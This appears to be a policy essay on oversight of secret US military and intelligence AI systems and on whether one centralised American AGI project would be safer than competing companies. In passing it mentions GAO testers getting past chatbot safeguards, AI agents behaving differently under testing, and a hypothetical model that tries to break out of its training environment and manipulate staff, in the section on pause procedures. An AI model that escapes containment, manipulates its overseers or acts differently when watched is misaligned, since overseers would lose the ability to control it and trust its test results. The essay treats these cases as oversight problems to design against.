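*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) begins with the paradox that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes, yet usually the least open to the public. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes this worse. A podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), explains that the outer box is the secrecy around national security work and the inner box is the AI, whose workings are hard to understand even for people who are allowed to see it.

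In one of the ten projects in GAO's survey, Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building AI agents that gather data from many sources into one interface run by a large language model, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. If the finished system warned of an imminent attack from a foreign network, Cyber Command might disable the network and then learn that it belonged to a hospital.

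| Question about the invented case | Who could find out | The obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system cost? | Congress, GAO | The money may sit in a broader budget line |
| Who approved the operation? | The inspector general | The defence secretary can halt the inquiry |
| Was it lawful? | The Pentagon's lawyers, congressional committees | A court may never hear the case |
| How did the system perform in tests? | The testers, and any committee that asks them | Few committee staff can judge the tests |
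| Why did the agents pick that network, and will they make the same mistake again? | Nobody, with confidence | Today's methods can't fully explain a large model's output |

A full clearance would remove most of the other obstacles, but investigators would still have trouble establishing why the system issued the warning. They could ask the system for its reasons, but its answer would be another output of the same model and might not describe how it reached the warning. They could also rerun the case, changing one piece of data at a time until the warning disappeared. They would then know which data mattered this time, but not what the agents will do with next month's data.

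Testing provides only limited assurance. If the system had passed 300 independent tests without a false alarm, its testers could be about 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate was below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent rate would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. If it then checked 2,000 networks a month, a rate just under 1 percent would still produce almost 20 false alarms. The estimate also depends on the test cases resembling real ones and on the agents behaving the same way when tested, which DARPA lists as an unsolved problem.

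Secrecy makes it harder to understand why an AI system behaves as it does. When a public chatbot fails, thousands of users and researchers can reproduce the failure, compare it with others and publish a likely cause. Perhaps a few dozen people could investigate a failure in the Cyber Command system, and many of them would have helped to build it.

### The US testing centre

The government employs specialists who test AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and examines companies' models, not the military's secret systems. But its public reports gave Congress and outside researchers technical findings that did not come from the developers.

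In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. In April the White House had forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now its acting director.

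On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously, as saying that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is plausible because a similar plan had surfaced a month earlier. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

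Critics told the Associated Press that political officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

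### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

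The White House has released little detail, so most of what outsiders know about the Force's charter comes from press reports, which Hindustan Times summarises. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The report is due at the start of February 2027, counting from the announcement. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

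*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority or budget. It can't issue rules or compel testimony, though its leaders keep the powers of their own offices. One of them, Ferguson, is running an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR while the Force coordinates with AI companies. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer have questioned whether a task force without authority from Congress can produce lasting protections.

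Kupor says the government will not simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. In an interview covered by MeriTalk, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check the results and enforce the law. This could improve oversight of private laboratories, but it would do much less for secret state programmes, because Clayton and Michael would be checking their own departments. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Michael is responsible for the Pentagon's AI office, including the division with three of its ten posts filled.

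### After the November elections

Democrats will control the Senate's committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the homeland security committee, plans one of the committee's first hearings on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. Both subjects mainly concern what AI could do to the public, so the hearing could leave out classified government research.

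The elections matter more for the armed services and intelligence committees. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies had put rapid adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". Reed and Warner were the senior Democrats on those two committees, so by custom they would be first in line to chair them. As chairs, they could schedule hearings and, with their committees' support, issue subpoenas. The new majority can also delay the president's nominees until officials answer questions.

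Congress faces considerable limits. It can cut off a programme's money only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An agency can fight a subpoena in court for months or years. The Senate can vote to release classified information over the president's objection, but it has always been very reluctant to. The most likely result is more questions in closed sessions, which could improve oversight without the public hearing much about it.

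### What secrecy protects, and what could be published

Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the Navy published the conditions in which its target recognition fails, an enemy would create them. A detailed account of how Cyber Command's agents misjudged a network would help anyone who wanted to fool them again. Defence officials also told GAO that more oversight would hurt their technology work, and delay is a disadvantage if a rival is moving quickly.

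Officials tend to withhold more than these arguments justify. An enemy gains almost nothing from learning that three of ten project officials don't know who will monitor their systems. In tests that MeriTalk describes, GAO investigators got around the safeguards of four commercial chatbots in less than 12 hours each and obtained information useful for attacks. GAO sensibly published that result but withheld the prompts and methods.

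Cleared technical staff would help Congress most. The Office of Technology Assessment advised members on scientific questions from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A new team of 20 engineers at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $8 million a year. They could run their own tests on the Cyber Command system instead of reading a summary of someone else's. They could not explain every output, but they could tell a committee how much the builders don't know. The law would have to let them into waived programmes too, or a member briefed on one would still have to assess it alone, as Rockefeller did. Recruiting the engineers may be harder than funding them, since the Pentagon could not fill its ten posts.

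Congress already uses classified annexes with public summaries, including for the Pentagon's report on AGI, but the agency usually decides what goes in the public part. Congress could fix this by specifying in law what it must include: how many AI systems the agency runs, how many have passed independent tests, how many it still monitors, and how many serious failures it has had. Small programmes might need to be grouped so that the totals did not reveal classified information. An agency could still miscount, but the Government Accountability Office could check the figures against the annex.

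Delayed publication suits test results and accident reports. Information is classified for ten years by default, which is a long time in AI, where a model may be obsolete in two. A two-year limit, with extensions only for weaknesses that still exist, would let outside researchers study failures while the lessons were still useful. The limit can't stop a dangerous programme, since the damage may come before publication, and officials would be tempted to extend every deadline. But managers would have more reason to fix faults promptly if they expected outsiders to read the accident reports within two years.

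## Would one centralised state project be safer?

A single state project could probably guard model weights better than competing companies do, and it would leave fewer developers racing each other. It could also alarm rival states, drive away researchers and give a few officials enormous power. No government has publicly merged its country's leading developers into one project, so the arguments on both sides rest on proposals, simple models and the history of the American atomic bomb.

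### What the proposals ask for

In *The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected alarming demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in AI laboratories, to change minds in Washington as abruptly as covid did in March 2020. The AI companies would then merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, so it need not mean outright nationalisation.

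That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The Commission named only two specific actions. Congress would fund broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of other defence orders. Neither action requires a single laboratory, a secret site or state ownership.

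The USCC's evidence for a race was weak. Lovely calls it "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, and the key findings in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) largely support this criticism. They describe Chinese investment, military AI and efforts to build advanced models, but do not identify a Chinese crash programme for AGI.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, proposed several parallel "moonshots" in a January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It reasoned that the country could support more than one because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. One would be a computing cluster on a military base, led by a general. SCSP also wanted officials to prepare ways to destroy or delay hostile AGI systems. It left the question of nationalisation open.

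*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how a national project could be made secure. The Harris brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists. They believe Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't check it.

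Calls for state control also come from the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants to seize the AI companies from "oligarchs" whose business he thinks is becoming embedded in the security state. Aschenbrenner's aim is almost the opposite, since he wants the security state to take charge.

By late 2026 the US government had adopted the Manhattan Project's name more than its structure. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), and the White House compared its Genesis Mission to the original. But the leading companies still compete, and there is no public sign that Congress has funded the Commission's programme or that anyone is building SCSP's cluster. Neither the Pentagon's AGI committee nor the Super Intelligence Force builds AI. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still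 prove correct.

### What happened in the Manhattan Project

The US government started the atomic bomb project and supervised it throughout, whereas private companies started the race to AGI. The Mint opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two efforts "polar opposites" for this reason.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Officials hid much of the money in the Army's budget under headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1943 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated military spending, to stop asking about a plant in Washington state. Stimson and his colleagues told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, when they needed much more money. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

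A project as large relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project would be harder to hide today. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate that the original cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion now, which is almost as much as the whole US intelligence budget request for 2026. Aschenbrenner thinks the government should not keep Congress uninformed again, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

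General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to tell people only what they needed to know for their jobs. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss the whole problem at weekly meetings because they could not design the weapon in isolation.

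Dividing the work also created a safety problem. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material in ways that could have started a chain reaction. They didn't know the danger because nobody had told them what the material was for. Los Alamos had to insist that they be told enough to handle it safely. An AI project that kept its safety researchers from knowing what other teams were training could make the same mistake.

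These precautions did not keep out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed bomb designs to Moscow. So did two Americans, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. It took that long partly because a country with a stolen design still has to produce plutonium. A state that stole model weights would only need enough chips to run them.

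### Would the weights be safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone requires a government project, since a private company probably couldn't withstand an all-out Chinese effort to steal its model weights. The government could vet staff, guard data centres and share intelligence about attacks. A RAND report sets out five levels of protection for AI models, from SL1, against hobby hackers, to SL5, against the most capable states. AI Frontiers describes what a project might need to reach SL5, including computers with no outside connection and hardware checked for hidden flaws.

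Private laboratories have an insider problem. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The charge is unproven, and Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force did not say that a foreign state was behind the alleged recording. Governments have insider problems too, and after Edward Snowden's leaks the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data.

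Suppose, for illustration, that each of five laboratories has an independent 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 67 percent. A merged project with a 10 percent annual risk would do far better, though its risk over five years would still reach 41 percent. A thief would also get the combined work of all five laboratories.

However, the protection may come from government assistance rather than from the merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states without such assistance. The government can assist a company without owning it or merging it with its competitors. Sella Nevo, lead author of the report on security levels, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's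 full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

Neither arrangement solves the problem of using the model safely. Nevo said there is currently no reliable way to ensure that nobody can extract sensitive information, including weights, from a model connected to the internet. Outsiders can also train a smaller model to imitate the larger model's answers. A state project could keep its best model offline, but then far fewer people would benefit from it.

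### Fewer racers and more time

Companies that fear each other may neglect safety problems to move faster, and one project would remove that pressure within a country. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leading team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller, and the lead tends to shrink as more teams join. Extending the model's formula to six teams, five American and one Chinese, gives a 72 percent chance of disaster with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2. With one project in each country, the chance falls to 42 percent.

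Greater enmity could cancel this benefit. If the six companies were only mildly hostile, with enmity of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 35 percent. If merging the American companies turned commercial competition into a contest between two hostile states, with enmity of 1, the chance would rise to 42 percent despite there being fewer racers. The calculation leaves out a possible benefit of merging. Combining staff and chips might give the American project a larger lead.

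A large lead could give a project time to deal with safety concerns. Aschenbrenner wants the option of delaying a training run by several months if a model's safety tests look ambiguous, and competing companies can't easily agree on such a delay. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could apply one set of rules for pausing without the risk of a less cautious American company overtaking it.

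But a project whose purpose is to win a race with China may not use the time it gains. Its managers would have promised Congress fast progress, and intelligence about Chinese progress would give them a reason to continue. The Commission's phrase "racing to and acquiring" does not obviously include stopping. Congress could reduce this problem by writing safety conditions into the law that creates the project.

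### How China might respond

Chessen and Martell warn that a secret military programme could provoke the race it was meant to win. They think the United States might not win a contest to build data centres and power stations, citing China's strength in large construction projects and its plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun, so American restraint would not prevent it. This is a serious objection if China is making an all-out effort to reach AGI, but the public evidence for such an effort is mixed. Harris and Harris also want the project tied to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, which goes beyond defence. Chinese officials who learned of that plan would have good reason to feel threatened, and might respond with the kind of sabotage already described in proposals for deterrence.

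### Money and people

A state project would have to catch up with private companies or absorb them. Matching the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would take $100 billion a year, about a seventh of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Some of that investment is for serving customers, but a government starting from nothing would still struggle to outspend them.

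The government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts and to control who gets scarce computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, even without formal nationalisation, this could in effect ban frontier training outside the project. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Staff would be harder to requisition. According to AI Frontiers, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, by one measure. Many of those who now live elsewhere might not get a security clearance. Others would refuse to work in isolation. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

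Supporters of strict vetting reasonably answer that China can put pressure on people with relatives there, but nationality is a poor test of loyalty. The Manhattan Project relied on foreign-born scientists such as Enrico Fermi, and a rule against foreigners would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. Controlling what each person can copy would also protect the project from disloyal citizens.

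### Power in few hands

Aschenbrenner thinks a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and elected leaders should control a technology this powerful. He trusts laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts company boards. This argument has some force because voters can't remove a chief executive.

*Situational Awareness* says in a footnote that a chief executive could seize power without employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. This weakens its argument for a state project, because the same could happen inside a government. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and analysts, a president who wanted to break the law might need the consent of far fewer people.

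Nuclear weapons are also a poor model for sharing control. Harris and Harris want safeguards analogous to the nuclear chain of command, so that nobody can use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on this authority and that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. She sees a similar danger in AI companies, whose chief executives can release powerful models on their own judgement. Giving that decision to a president would be more democratic, but one person would still make it.

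A merger would remove some existing checks too. Competing companies have reasons to expose each other's failures, and unhappy researchers can move to a rival. A researcher who left a single secret project might have nowhere else to do frontier work and would break the law by describing the project.

### Designing a project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case it does.

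| Feature | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Reporting rules and protected channels for dissent | Leaders learning of a danger too late |
| Pause procedures | Training continuing while staff seek permission to stop |
| A board with legal authority | Managers approving their own risky decisions |
| Separate audit and risk teams | Safety rules that work only on paper, and biased estimates of risk |
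| A geopolitics division | Improvised responses to theft, military threats or an internal power grab |
| A verification project | An agreement with rivals failing because nobody can check it |
| Limits on automated research | AI speeding up its own development beyond human control |

For example, suppose an engineer notices a model trying to break out of its training environment. The engineer could order a halt through a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The engineer might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether training could resume.

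To resume work after a pause, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. The board would also require one before a new training run, before staff used a finished model, and before anyone gave the model more access. A supermajority would have to agree each time. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

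Leaders would also receive reports at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute, which counts improvements in methods as well as computing power, grew by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's used six. Over a 10,000-fold increase, a factor of two would produce 13 reports, while a factor of six would produce five.

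The board is the part of the proposal that differs most from the Manhattan Project's arrangements. In 1945 a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of civilian experts binding powers in law. The board would decide whether a model was safe enough to train or use internally, but not how to use it against a rival.

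The weak point of these features is the president, who would appoint the board and might badly want the project to win. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 show how quickly a president can remove overseers. Congress could give board members fixed terms and limit the grounds for dismissal, but courts might not uphold such limits. Hastings-Woodhouse says that concentration of power needs serious attention but treats the wider problem as outside the proposal's scope.

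### Other ways to organise the work

Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. Apollo cost about the same share of the economy, but civilians ran it in public. Their Apollo-style AI programme would fund education, energy, safety research and approaches that companies neglect. They argue that openness would earn public trust and make the programme look less threatening to China.

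Openness would have limits, since its proponents also want to protect the most expensive models from theft. A government could also run a secret programme alongside an open one, as the United States did when it operated its first spy satellites in secret while publicising Apollo.

A multinational laboratory would share control among governments, as in the plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. If China and the United States both belonged, neither would need to race the other, but each would have to trust the other with access to the model weights. Aschenbrenner imagines a narrower alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States to pool their atomic work. That agreement brought skilled British scientists to Los Alamos, but also the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946, so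 a smaller partner in an AI alliance would want more than a promise of continued access.

Private development under state security rules is closest to current American policy, although most of the rules don't exist yet. The leading companies have accepted voluntary safety principles. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says that a company is responsible if its AI hacks a website. Congress could go further by requiring strong protection for model weights and background checks for the few people who can copy them. Companies would keep their staff and money, and no single office would control every frontier model. The companies would also keep racing each other, so the rules would need a way to make them all pause together.

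Of these options, strict rules for private companies look like the safest place to start, because a government can more easily merge companies later than split up a secret project that already has the best models. The main objection is delay. Harris and Harris warn that secure data centres take years to build, so a government that waited for a crisis might have to merge the laboratories before it could protect them. But the government could start building those facilities now and let companies use them, without first deciding whether a single project should take over.
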